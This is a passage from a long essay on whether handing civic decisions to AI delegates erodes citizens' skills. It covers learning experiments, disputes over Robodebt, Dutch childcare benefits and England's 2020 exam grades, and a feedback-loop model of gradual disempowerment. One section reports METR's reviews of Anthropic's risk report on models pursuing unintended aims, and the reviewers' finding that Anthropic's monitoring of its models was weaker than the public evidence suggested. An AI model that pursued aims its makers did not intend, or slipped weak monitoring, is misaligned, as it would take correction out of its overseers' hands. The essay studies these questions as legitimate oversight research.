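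This is mildly reassuring about residents who attended meetings in the school hall for ten springs. But a doctor using the software still practises most of her job, because she steers the camera, watches the screen and decides what to remove, while a resident whose delegate votes for her gets no practice at all.

### People who were still learning

The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger, because it comes from randomised experiments. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues studied nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The students practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. One group had only textbooks and notes, another had an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version that teachers helped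 design, which gave hints instead of answers.

Students with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those with textbooks, but 17% worse on an exam that everyone took without help. Students with the version that gave hints did 127% better in practice and about as well as the textbook group on the exam. The hints prevented most of the harm, but the gains in practice did not lead to better exam results.

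Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested 52 programmers on Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could ask an AI assistant for help with two tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it. Those who used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without the assistant ran into more errors and fixed them on their own. Of everything these experiments measured, finding errors is the closest to oversight, since a person checking an AI system also has to find faults in work that looks finished.

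Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant:

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
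| Left all the code to it | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with a question or two, then left the code to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so the curious ones may have learned more regardless. Still, people in the top and fourth rows all started by having the assistant write the code, but the two in the top row then asked about it. A resident could likewise ask a delegate why it ranked the storm drain above the playground, though nothing would require her to.

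A randomised study from the second half of 2026, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues), found less harm. In it, 124 people solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. For 20 minutes, some of them could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right. When everyone later worked alone, all groups were equally accurate. People who had been able to get help for only a small fraction of a point took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help. There is weak evidence that they also improved less overall.

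How much of their time people spent thinking before they asked for help predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked did not. People's results with help also overstated what they could do without it. A council could similarly overestimate its residents' abilities if it judged them by the polished letters they now send with AI's help.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that records of how people use AI show them using skills they already have, and reveal much less about whether they are gaining new ones. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only on a small scale. The paper concludes that current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale.

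*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) gets closer to that scale by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers practise and compete, from 2018 to 2025. Users improved more slowly if their practice records showed a pattern that may indicate reliance on AI. The pattern was not linked to slower progress among users who had made the teams for two elite contests. One explanation is that these contests, which prohibit AI, select people who use it to practise more instead of less. Citizens face no such contest, so nothing would reveal which residents had learned from their delegates instead of only relying on them.

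Learning with AI does not always weaken skills. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with colonoscopy software later performed better than those who trained without it. The study used past records from only six doctors, so it is much weaker evidence than the school experiment. Still, it is plausible that a tool that highlights something for the learner to examine and judge teaches more than one that gives the answer.

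### Giving up sooner

People may also keep a skill but stop making the effort to use it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three experiments. Some participants solved problems with GPT-5 available in a sidebar until the researchers removed it without warning, while others worked alone. Everyone finished with three problems to solve unaided and could skip any of them without penalty.

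| Task | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The second experiment is the most reliable. In the first, the researchers dropped people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants who had AI could pass by copying its answers. After the researchers fixed this flaw, the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

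In all three experiments, the difference in skipped problems is about half as large as the difference in correct answers. So up to half of the apparent loss of ability may come from people not trying, though it may be less, since some who skipped a problem would have got it wrong. The rest of the gap probably reflects the practice that the other group had just had, since adults do not forget fractions in a quarter of an hour.

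Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel excessive. In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants again chose how to use the AI, so the gap may reflect differences between the people in each group.

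The researchers tested everyone immediately, so the effect might have vanished by the next morning. The participants' pay also did not depend on their answers, so they had much less reason to persist than a resident about to lose her bus stop.

Other studies find that people put in less effort when they use AI, but this is weaker evidence that they lose skill. In a 2025 survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, knowledge workers reported putting less effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. They probably get less practice as a result, but they may be just as able to do the tasks they hand over. Small brain-recording studies, such as one by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) on essay writing with ChatGPT, have a similar limit. Lower brain activity during a task suggests that a person is less engaged in it, but only a later test without the tool can show whether she has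 become worse at it.

### Letting a chatbot speak for you

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can lose influence without losing any ability. In one example, a woman values a forest that a developer wants to clear. She is short of time, so she asks a chatbot to write her public comment. If the comment misstates her view, she has acted against her own values, even though she could have written an accurate comment herself.

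To see how common such risks are, Sharma and colleagues had Claude rate 1.5 million of its conversations with users from one week of December 2025. They looked for three risks: that the conversation could distort the user's beliefs, that the user handed over moral judgements, and that the user handed over important personal actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In conversations about society and culture, the category closest to politics, about 5% carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three.

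These are estimates of what could go wrong, since transcripts rarely show whether a user sent the comment or what she really believed. Two of the four co-authors, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, but their results are not especially flattering to it. Users rated riskier conversations more favorably than average. Among rated conversations, the share that were risky also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, perhaps because different people were giving ratings.

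The approving ratings matter for oversight because a resident who is pleased with a comment that misrepresents her has no reason to complain, and the council has no way to know it should ask her.

### Staying away from AI

AI can also put people off taking part, even if they never rely on it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked 1,850 Germans how interested they would be in joining a public deliberation. Each person first read descriptions of six tasks in the deliberation, such as summarising contributions, checking facts or calming disruptive speakers, with three randomly assigned to humans and three to AI.

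People's interest in taking part was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, on a scale where answers averaged about 4. This "AI penalty" is small, at about 0.15 standard deviations. People also expected the deliberation to be worse. They particularly disliked AI summarising opinions and organising arguments, but did not mind it checking facts. Governments use AI in public participation mostly for summarising, so they may be saving labour on the task that residents would most like a person to do.

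The drop in interest in taking part depended on people's attitudes to AI. Those who saw large benefits in AI were more interested when it ran the deliberation, while those who saw large risks were less interested. A city that used AI this way might therefore put off the residents most inclined to check what the AI was doing.

These findings measure stated interest in a hypothetical event. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch accept that experience may make people more favourable, as the Habermas Machine's good reception suggests. But residents have to decide whether to attend before they have that experience.

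Voting advice applications do not seem to put people off voting. In the studies that Munzert and Ramirez Ruiz combined, users were more likely than non-users to say they had voted. If 70% of non-users vote, the difference they found corresponds to about 81% of users voting. Much of that difference could be a selection effect, and some people say they voted when they didn't, so the result doesn't establish that advice strengthens the will to vote. These applications are also questionnaires with fixed answers, and a chatbot that offers to decide a person's whole ballot might have a different effect.

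### A tool built to train people

Some researchers are using AI to teach the skills that critics fear it will erode. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, built a platform on which users practise finding a policy that many people can support. It draws on recorded interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and whether companies should favour domestic workers. A user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how much each of the 90 would support it. The user can click on a person to hear about a minute of that person's own words, then revise the draft and see how the predicted support changes.

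Ravi and colleagues tested Agora on 44 American university students. Some used the full version, which let them hear the voices, and others saw only the distribution of predicted support. Students who used the full version rated their understanding of other people higher (5.60 out of 7, compared with 4.72). Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more often, with an average score of 0.59 out of 1, compared with 0.31.

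Both groups reached about the same predicted support, 70 to 75%. Some students in the group without the voices got there by making their policies vaguer. One described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement itself". A training tool can teach political skills that a city wouldn't want to teach, depending on what it rewards. Agora's score rose with predicted support whether or not a student had dealt with anyone's objection.

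Ravi and colleagues did not test whether the students could find a consensus without Agora. The experiment lasted one session, and both groups used a version of the tool. It therefore shows that hearing people's reasons helps while people are using the tool, but not that Agora leaves them more capable once it is gone, which is Krakauer's test. The students also never faced an opponent who could reply.

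### From fractions to town halls

The laboratory results are most likely to apply to civic tasks that people do alone, such as reading a budget, judging whether a summary is fair or drafting an objection. These tasks resemble schoolwork or programming, and a newcomer who always gets the finished text from AI will probably learn them less well. The evidence is weaker for speaking at a meeting or recruiting neighbours, which none of these experiments tested. But any loss of those skills may be harder to repair than experiments on individuals suggest, because nobody can practise them alone.

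People also practise civic skills far less often than professional ones. The Polish doctors carried out hundreds of unassisted colonoscopies in three months, while the imaginary city votes on its budget once a year. Missing one vote removes only an evening or two of practice, so most residents have little skill to lose. But people also learn slowly when they practise once a year, and nobody tells a resident whether her objection was right or what the right answer was. A newcomer might need many years to learn what a programmer picks up in an afternoon, and it could take decades for anyone to notice what she hadn't learned.

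A more basic objection is that these experiments measure what people can do alone, which may not matter because a resident who wants to challenge her city will probably have a chatbot to help her. This objection is convincing when the task is drafting a letter, but less so when it is judging whether the letter is right, especially if her chatbot runs on the same model as the city's AI delegates and makes the same mistakes. A chatbot also can't make her want to object.

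Newer tools could also increase the losses. The programmers had to describe their problems to a chat assistant, and some learned from working out what to ask. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents that carry out a whole task with little instruction. A delegate that votes overnight is such an agent.

### A trial that would settle more

A direct test would give residents AI delegates for several years, take them away, and see what those residents could and would do as citizens. It could work as follows:

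1. Researchers find about 100 districts that hold participatory budgets and divide them at random into three groups. In one, residents vote as before. In another, AI delegates vote for anyone who accepts one. In the last, an AI assistant asks residents questions and gives hints, but they fill in their own ballots. Whole districts have to share a method because neighbours influence each other.
2. The districts run three annual budgets this way. In the fourth year, everyone goes back to voting without AI.
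3. That year, researchers test a random sample of residents from every district, whether or not they had used the AI. Testing only users would bring back the selection effect. Each resident looks for errors planted in a mock council report, writes an objection, and tries to agree on a statement with two neighbours who hold other views. Half of them may use an independent chatbot. Assessors mark the results without knowing who came from which district.
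4. Separately, researchers count who comes to the real budget meeting or files a real objection without any prompting.

The tests would have to be supervised. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Comparing residents who took part before the trial with those who had just turned eighteen or moved in would separate the possible kinds of harm:

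| Result in the delegate districts | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Experienced residents do worse on the tests | They lost skills they had |
| Only newcomers do worse | They never acquired the skills |
| Test scores are the same, but fewer people come or object | They have the skills but do not use them |
| Residents do worse alone but as well with a chatbot | The loss matters only if they cannot get independent help |

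The trial would need to be large, because people in the same district tend to resemble each other and so tell researchers less than the same number of strangers would. A standard approximation is:

people per group = (16 ÷ *d*²) × [1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*]

Here *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations, *m* is the number of people tested in each district, and *r* is the share of the variation in scores that lies between districts. The gap in Liu and colleagues' second experiment was 0.2 standard deviations. With 30 people per district and an assumed *r* of 0.05, researchers would need 400 × 2.45 = 980 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that size. That is about 33 districts per group and nearly 3,000 people in all, so several cities would have to take part.

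A smaller experiment could begin sooner. Researchers could invite Agora's users back a month later, along with students who had never used it, and ask them to settle a local dispute in person, without AI, with people who disagree with them.

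## Who has contested public AI systems, and what did it take?

No city has run such a trial, but governments have used faulty automated systems, and people have had to find the faults and get officials to fix them. Three of these disputes, in Australia, the Netherlands and England, have long public records.

All three systems were simpler than an AI delegate. The Australian one divided one number by another, and the English one applied a statistical formula. The Dutch one was a model that learned from past cases, and it operated alongside harsh rules and suspicious officials. A more complicated system would probably take more skill to contest, so these cases suggest the minimum that overseeing AI requires.

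### Debts by division

From 2015 the Australian government compared tax records with welfare payments to find people who had been overpaid. The scheme, later known as Robodebt, went wrong because tax records showed annual earnings, while benefits depended on fortnightly earnings. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed unemployment benefit from January to June. The system divided her earnings by 26 and treated her as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no work. Unless she could produce old payslips, the government claimed she owed it money.

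According to the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in late 2014, before it began, that averaging did not fit the law. The first outsiders to notice the problem were people who got the letters. Many complained around Christmas 2016, and volunteers set up #NotMyDebt, a website where people described their debts. Hundreds of similar stories suggested a fault in the method, where someone who saw only their own letter might have blamed a careless clerk.

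In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. He ruled the same way in several more cases. The government did not appeal, so no higher court considered the point, and the tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind. The government kept sending debt letters, and voters re-elected it in May 2019.

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then took the scheme to the Federal Court. It first acted for a nurse, Madeleine Masterton, and the government cancelled her debt before trial. Its next client was Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. In November 2019, almost three years after the first wave of complaints, the government conceded that it had no lawful basis for her debt. It had stopped relying on averages alone a week earlier. In a later class action, the court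 found that the government had claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people without legal basis. The royal commission, which a new government set up in 2022, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Almost anyone with payslips could see that their own debt was wrong, but it took a few lawyers, already in practice and paid by an organisation, to show that the whole scheme was unlawful.

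### Dutch childcare benefits

In 2014 the Dutch tax office stopped the childcare benefits of several hundred families who used one agency in Eindhoven, because it suspected the agency of fraud. Under the rules of the time, parents could have to repay everything they had received, sometimes tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, noticed that the tax office could not say what each family had done wrong, and that many of the parents had a second nationality.

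Sandra Palmen, one of the tax office's own lawyers, agreed with her and wrote in a 2017 memo that the office had treated these parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on the memo, and parliament learned of it only in 2020. In 2017 the National Ombudsman also criticised the treatment of 232 families, with little effect.

From 2018, reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL published a series of stories, while two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, kept asking ministers for documents. The country's highest administrative court, which had upheld demands for full repayment for years, changed its position in October 2019. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded that officials, ministers, parliament and the courts had all failed the parents. The cabinet resigned the next month, more than six years after the Eindhoven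 families lost their benefits. The state offered each wronged parent at least €30,000, and tens of thousands have qualified. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party still came first in the March 2021 election.

The algorithm became an issue late. Since 2013 the tax office had used a model that scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant was Dutch, and officials examined those with the highest scores. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Parents could not have discovered it themselves, since they never saw their scores or anyone else's. The model had not picked out the Eindhoven families, whom investigators reached through their agency. The parents were fighting the repayments, and the model came to light because other people kept investigating.

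Perhaps a few dozen people did most of this work. Many of the parents could not help because they were deep in debt and had learned from repeated refusals that complaining achieved nothing.

### Four days in August

England cancelled its school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to grade and rank their pupils, then used a formula to stop the grades from being too generous. In large classes the formula mostly ignored the teachers' grades and gave the class roughly the same spread of results as earlier pupils at the school, adjusted for the 2020 pupils' previous exam results. It then assigned those grades in the teachers' rank order. An excellent pupil could therefore miss a top grade because her school had rarely got them before. In very small classes, which are more common at private schools, the teachers' grades stood.

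Huy Duong, a parent with a background in statistics, worked out from Ofqual's published figures that the formula would lower about 39% of A-level grades. His estimate, which *The Guardian* reported a few days before the results, was almost exactly right. The Royal Statistical Society had offered Ofqual expert help in April, but Ofqual wanted the experts to sign a confidentiality agreement that the society thought too restrictive.

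None of these warnings changed the plan. The results came out on 13 August, and within days pupils protested in London against "the algorithm". Head teachers and Conservative MPs complained. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old helped by the campaign group Foxglove, threatened to take Ofqual to court. Scotland had already abandoned a similar system. On 17 August the government gave in, and pupils received their teachers' grade if it was higher than the algorithm's.

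Most of the protesters had never voted in a general election, so years of civic practice can hardly explain their success. They had other advantages. Hundreds of thousands of pupils got their results on the same morning, could compare them with their teachers' predictions, and were already in touch through their schools. Their parents included journalists, lawyers and government supporters. Robodebt's victims, by contrast, got their letters at different times and mostly had no reason to know each other, and many were ashamed to owe money.

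The quick withdrawal also caused problems. The protesters could see that the results were unfair, and public anger was enough to get the system withdrawn, but designing a better formula would have taken statisticians and more than four days. With the system gone, the share of A-level grades at A or above was well over a third, up from about a quarter in 2019, and some universities suddenly had more students than places.

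### Disputing a decision in Amsterdam

Most faults in public systems never become national scandals. To find out what everyday disputes require, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Contestable Camera Cars*, interviewed 17 Amsterdam civil servants who work with AI. The civil servants first watched a two-minute video about an imaginary camera car that spots rubbish in the street, makes mistakes, and improves after residents object.

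Amsterdam uses camera cars to enforce parking rules. Software reads the number plates and checks them against a register, and a person looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. The driver then has six weeks to appeal through a website that shows the photographs. A separate service will object on her behalf for free, so she needs very little skill to dispute a fine.

The civil servants thought disputing the system itself was much harder. People see only what happened to them and may not know that an algorithm played any part in the decision. Some residents wrongly believed that the parking cars recorded people's faces. The technical measures confuse officials too. One civil servant said colleagues had described a score of 0.8, on a measure of how well the software outlines an object, as 80% accuracy. Residents also have to find the right office in a complicated city government,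 and those who think the city never solves their problems may not bother to look.

Several of the civil servants worried about *reporting inequality*. Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than people in poorer ones, so they get more than their fair share of the city's service. If the city adjusted its software whenever somebody complained, it could favour them further. A system that detects rubbish by camera may be fairer than one that relies on complaints, an argument for automation that people who praise active citizens tend to overlook.

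Elections do not automatically correct these systems either. Civil servants told Alfrink and colleagues that when a new council changes a policy, nobody routinely updates the software that applies the old one. A resident could campaign for a new parking policy, win, and still get a fine under the old rules. These are the views of officials in one rich city, and residents might describe their difficulties differently.

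### When a chatbot writes the appeal

Software has for years helped people appeal official decisions. In 2016 *The Guardian* reported that DoNotPay, a chatbot written by a student, Joshua Browder, had helped people overturn 160,000 parking tickets in London and New York. It asked users a few set questions and filled in a letter. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against the company for advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one.

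Newer tools do more. Objector, a British service that *The Guardian* described in November 2025, reads a planning application, ranks the possible grounds for objecting, and writes both a letter and a speech for the planning committee. Its founders had spent a lot of time fighting a development near their home. Specialists benefit too, such as reporters at CalMatters, a California newsroom that uses AI to go through state legislators' hearings, votes and donations and suggest leads. There is much less evidence of people using AI to organise than to read and write.

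AI writing tools can replace civic skill when the rules are settled and an official has to reply, as with a parking fine. They may also reduce inequality in who reports problems, because people who write badly gain the most from help with writing. But users still need to know when there is something to object to and to recognise a bad argument. Courts in several countries have caught people, many of them without lawyers, citing cases that a chatbot had invented. A resident who can't spot a fake precedent may do worse with a chatbot's confident letter than with a clumsy one she wrote herself.

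Robodebt also suggests that easier appeals might not have ended the scheme any sooner. A chatbot in 2016 could have explained the averaging error to everyone who got a letter, and many more people would have had their debts cancelled. But the government could still have cancelled the debts of people who challenged them, as it did with Masterton, and kept collecting from the rest until somebody connected the cases.

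Murray-Rust and colleagues give Turkopticon as an example of a tool that does connect them. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, kept its workers from sharing information about the jobs. Two researchers built Turkopticon, which let workers warn each other about bad employers and then act together to get better work. The northerners of the imaginary city could use something similar to compare their own wishes with their delegates' votes. It would work only if enough residents knew what they wanted and took the trouble to enter it.

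### Forty defeats for data centres

The largest recent contest over AI in the United States was over data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota.

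Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that voters were angry about utility bills, water and air pollution. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control. Voters were objecting to the data centres rather than to anything an AI system had decided. They didn't need to know about machine learning to do this, only to have a reason to think data centres were raising their electricity bills.

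The campaigns needed organisation. According to Mahoney, more than half of the measures came from citizens rather than elected officials, so residents had to draft them and gather support before a vote. Mahoney traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups such as Memphis Community Against Pollution had challenged a data centre owned by Elon Musk's xAI. In northern Florida, Jamil Davis of Black Voters Matter knocked on doors and asked people about their problems before asking them to vote. He said they almost always brought up utility bills and data centres.

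Democratic candidates at every level also campaigned on the issue in Texas, which is not among the ten states with measures. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports that the incoming senator wants to end a tax exemption for data centres. An organiser in El Paso told her that rural voters had noticed officials closing schools for lack of money while giving billions to data centres.

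These votes are good evidence that Americans can still organise and win against a rich industry when AI affects them visibly, but weak evidence that they can oversee AI delegates. A yes-or-no vote on a building cannot correct the way a model ranks a storm drain. Refusing the building may not affect a city's delegates at all, since they may run on computers in another state. The votes also depended on residents casting their own ballots rather than delegating the decision to AI.

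### What the evaluators could see

At the other extreme, a few specialists do the checking and the public does almost none, as with METR, an independent organisation that tests advanced AI systems. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on whether its models could cause catastrophic harm. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the part about models pursuing aims their makers did not intend.

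The three reviewers, who had read the internal version of the report, agreed that this risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic monitored its models less well than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with the same expertise who read only the published report would have overestimated that monitoring.

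Jurkovic and colleagues also had a limited view. They worked from the report alone, without checking the data behind it, and describe their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. The terms improved on 15 October, when Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff almost the same access to its systems as its own risk team and would have no veto over their risk analysis, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet *Nihon Jiji Shimbun*.

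METR used greater access to produce two more publications in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk had been low, but thought that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

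A British House of Commons committee asked to see the full study. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the missing material could help competitors, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day that his committee had a responsibility to scrutinise AI and needed the evidence to do so. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

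Outsiders lacked access here, so more skilful citizens would not have helped. METR has access because Anthropic grants it. Voters elected the committee's members, and a legislature can pass a law compelling companies to open their records. Citizens who cannot read a risk report can still demand such a law.

### Would the specialists have won alone?

Specialists were often right but ignored. Carney, Palmen, the Dutch ombudsman and government lawyers in Australia all identified serious faults years before anyone corrected them, and Ofqual went ahead despite Duong's estimate. These critics knew enough to judge the systems but had no power to stop them, and the officials who had that power did not want to use it.

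| Contest | Civic capacity that mattered most | Would specialists have succeeded without public pressure? |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Legal skill; organisation, through legal aid and an online campaign | Probably, in court, but refunds and an inquiry might have been smaller or later |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Skill and persistence in a few people; organisation, through the press and parliament | Unlikely, since internal advice and the ombudsman had failed |
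| English exam grades | Confidence; contacts that pupils and parents already had | No, or not in time for that year's university places |
| US data centres | The habit of voting; local organisation | Doubtful, since few measures would have reached the ballot |
| METR's reviews | Specialist skill | They can judge and publish, but cannot compel Anthropic to act |

Robodebt is the best case for relying on specialists, because a court can order a government to stop even if most voters don't care. But the lawyers still needed a client like Amato, who believed her debt was wrong and was willing to spend months disputing it when many others simply paid. In the Dutch case, public pressure came less from crowds than from persistent reporters and members of parliament. The reporters could persist because readers bought newspapers, and the members of parliament could because voters had elected them.

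These contests needed only a few people who understood the system, and a larger number who were willing to complain, share their stories or vote. That is less than Mill hoped for from citizens, but more than a society would have if everyone left public business to their delegates. Outrage can substitute for the larger group more easily when the harm is obvious, as it was in England, than when it is hidden.

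These cases are a biased sample, because inquiries and news reports cover faults that somebody eventually exposed. Nobody can count the systems that wronged people who never found out. The disputes also took place among people who had not spent years leaving decisions to AI delegates, so they show what oversight took before any loss of capacity that delegation might cause.

The northerners of the imaginary city would have a harder task than any of these complainants, because no northerner gets a demand for money or a grade she can compare with her teacher's prediction. They are most like the Dutch parents, a small group facing a hidden pattern that the authorities were reluctant to look for. The parents needed more than six years, and it helped that the man who ran their childcare agency was married to a lawyer.

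## Does erosion feed on itself, and does it lead to gradual disempowerment?

The Dutch parents won because a few lawyers, reporters and members of parliament knew how to pursue a tax office for years. If delegation leaves fewer people who know how to do this, the next fault will take longer to correct, and the authorities may delegate more in the meantime. The added delegation would then erode civic capacity further, so a small loss could grow into a large one.

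### The loop and its gain

Delegation lowers civic capacity when people stop practising, and lower capacity can then lead to more delegation. Residents who find a budget hard to read have more reason to leave it to an AI delegate, and a council that meets fewer objections can give the delegates more to decide.

*The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) describes the same loop in individuals. As AI improves, people hand over tasks they could have done themselves. They get less practice and become worse at those tasks, so more tasks seem worth handing over. The paper acknowledges that nobody has followed people over time to test the complete loop.

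How much damage the loop does depends on its *gain*, the further loss that each unit of loss causes:

gain = further loss ÷ the loss that caused it

Suppose 600 residents of the imaginary city can read its budget well enough to object to a bad one, and introducing AI delegates causes 60 of them to lose that ability. Neighbours who used to ask those 60 for help now rely on their delegates. The council hears fewer complaints and lets the delegates decide on roads as well, and more residents fall out of practice.

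| Gain | Lost at first | Second round | Third round | Fourth round | Eventual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.06 | About 67 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 15 | 7.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | All 600, after ten rounds |

As long as the gain is below 1, the rounds shrink and the loss levels off:

eventual loss = first loss ÷ (1 − gain)

If the gain is 1, each round of erosion is as large as the last, and if it is above 1, each round is larger. The carry-over from missed votes acts as a gain of this kind. It averaged about 0.1 in the American birthday studies, but that figure covers only the habit of voting. Nobody has measured the gain for civic capacity as a whole.

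A steady decline would not prove that the gain is high. If a better delegate came out every year and each caused another 60 residents to lose their ability, all 600 would lose it in ten years without any feedback. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to check whether the losses continued after the city stopped extending delegation.

The loop's gain is the product of the strengths of its two links. If ten residents lose the ability, 25 others might delegate more as a result, and one in five of those 25 might then lose it too. Ten losses would have caused five more, for a gain of 0.5. Halving the strength of either link would halve the gain.

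Evidence for the first link, from delegation to lower skill, comes mostly from experiments in which newcomers to a skill learned less when AI did the work. There is less evidence for the second link, from lower skill to more delegation. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites research in which 42% of non-expert physicians accepted wrong diagnoses from an AI system, and in which less experienced programmers accepted more of an AI assistant's suggestions. Both findings fit the second link, but they compare different people at one time, so they do not show that anyone delegated more because their own skill had declined.

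### Permanent loss with a low gain

A low gain is reassuring only if it stays low. Suppose newcomers learn to draft budget proposals by working beside experienced residents in a workshop that needs at least 20 experienced people to run. If the number of experienced residents falls from 60 to 40, the workshop can still train replacements. If it falls to 15, the workshop closes, nobody trains newcomers, and the city loses the remaining 15 as they move away or retire. The gain is close to zero above the threshold of 20 and very high below it.

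Loss can also be permanent without any feedback, if rebuilding costs more than maintaining. Say the workshop costs €20,000 a year to run and is worth €25,000 to the city, so a sensible council keeps it. If the council lets it lapse and must then spend €100,000 on finding and training new people, the yearly surplus of €5,000 would take 20 years to repay that. A council that would have kept the workshop running probably won't restart it if it faces an election in four years.

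Park and colleagues, three electrical engineers, put a threshold into a mathematical model of how people lose skills to AI. *H* is people's capability, from 0 to 1, and *D* is the share of tasks they delegate:

rate of change of *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first equation has two parts, learning and forgetting. People learn only from the tasks they still do, and they learn faster if they already have some skill. Forgetting increases with delegation. The speeds of learning and forgetting are *α* and *β*, and *ε* is a small constant that lets people with no skill start learning. In the second equation, delegation grows whenever AI is more capable than people, and it grows faster if other people are delegating.

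In their simulations, a small improvement in the AI can cause people's average capability to collapse. People's average stays above 0.80 while the AI's capability is below 0.80, but falls to 0.59 when the AI reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when the AI reaches 0.90.

Park and colleagues acknowledge that this cliff comes from their equations and has not appeared in data. They chose the forgetting rates to match declines that others had observed. One of these was the fall in Polish doctors' detection of growths, which the later Norwegian trial did not find. Because they fitted one adjustable rate to one decline in each field, the match was bound to be exact.

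They also conclude that a society that had delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, but their equation gives weak support for this. If delegation stops completely, people who start with no capability reach half of the maximum in about 4.6 ÷ *α* units of time, and people who start at a tenth of the maximum need about 2.1 ÷ *α*. Losing all capability rather than nine tenths of it therefore roughly doubles the recovery time, which matters but doesn't make the loss irreversible. In the model, dependence lasts mainly because people never have a reason to give up a more capable AI, but a city that did withdraw its delegates would start to recover.

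### When nobody leaves answers for others

Another kind of threshold concerns shared knowledge. A resident who works out why her street lost its bus stop may tell her neighbours, who can use the explanation in their own disputes. If a delegate answers each resident privately, each may be better informed without her neighbours learning anything from it.

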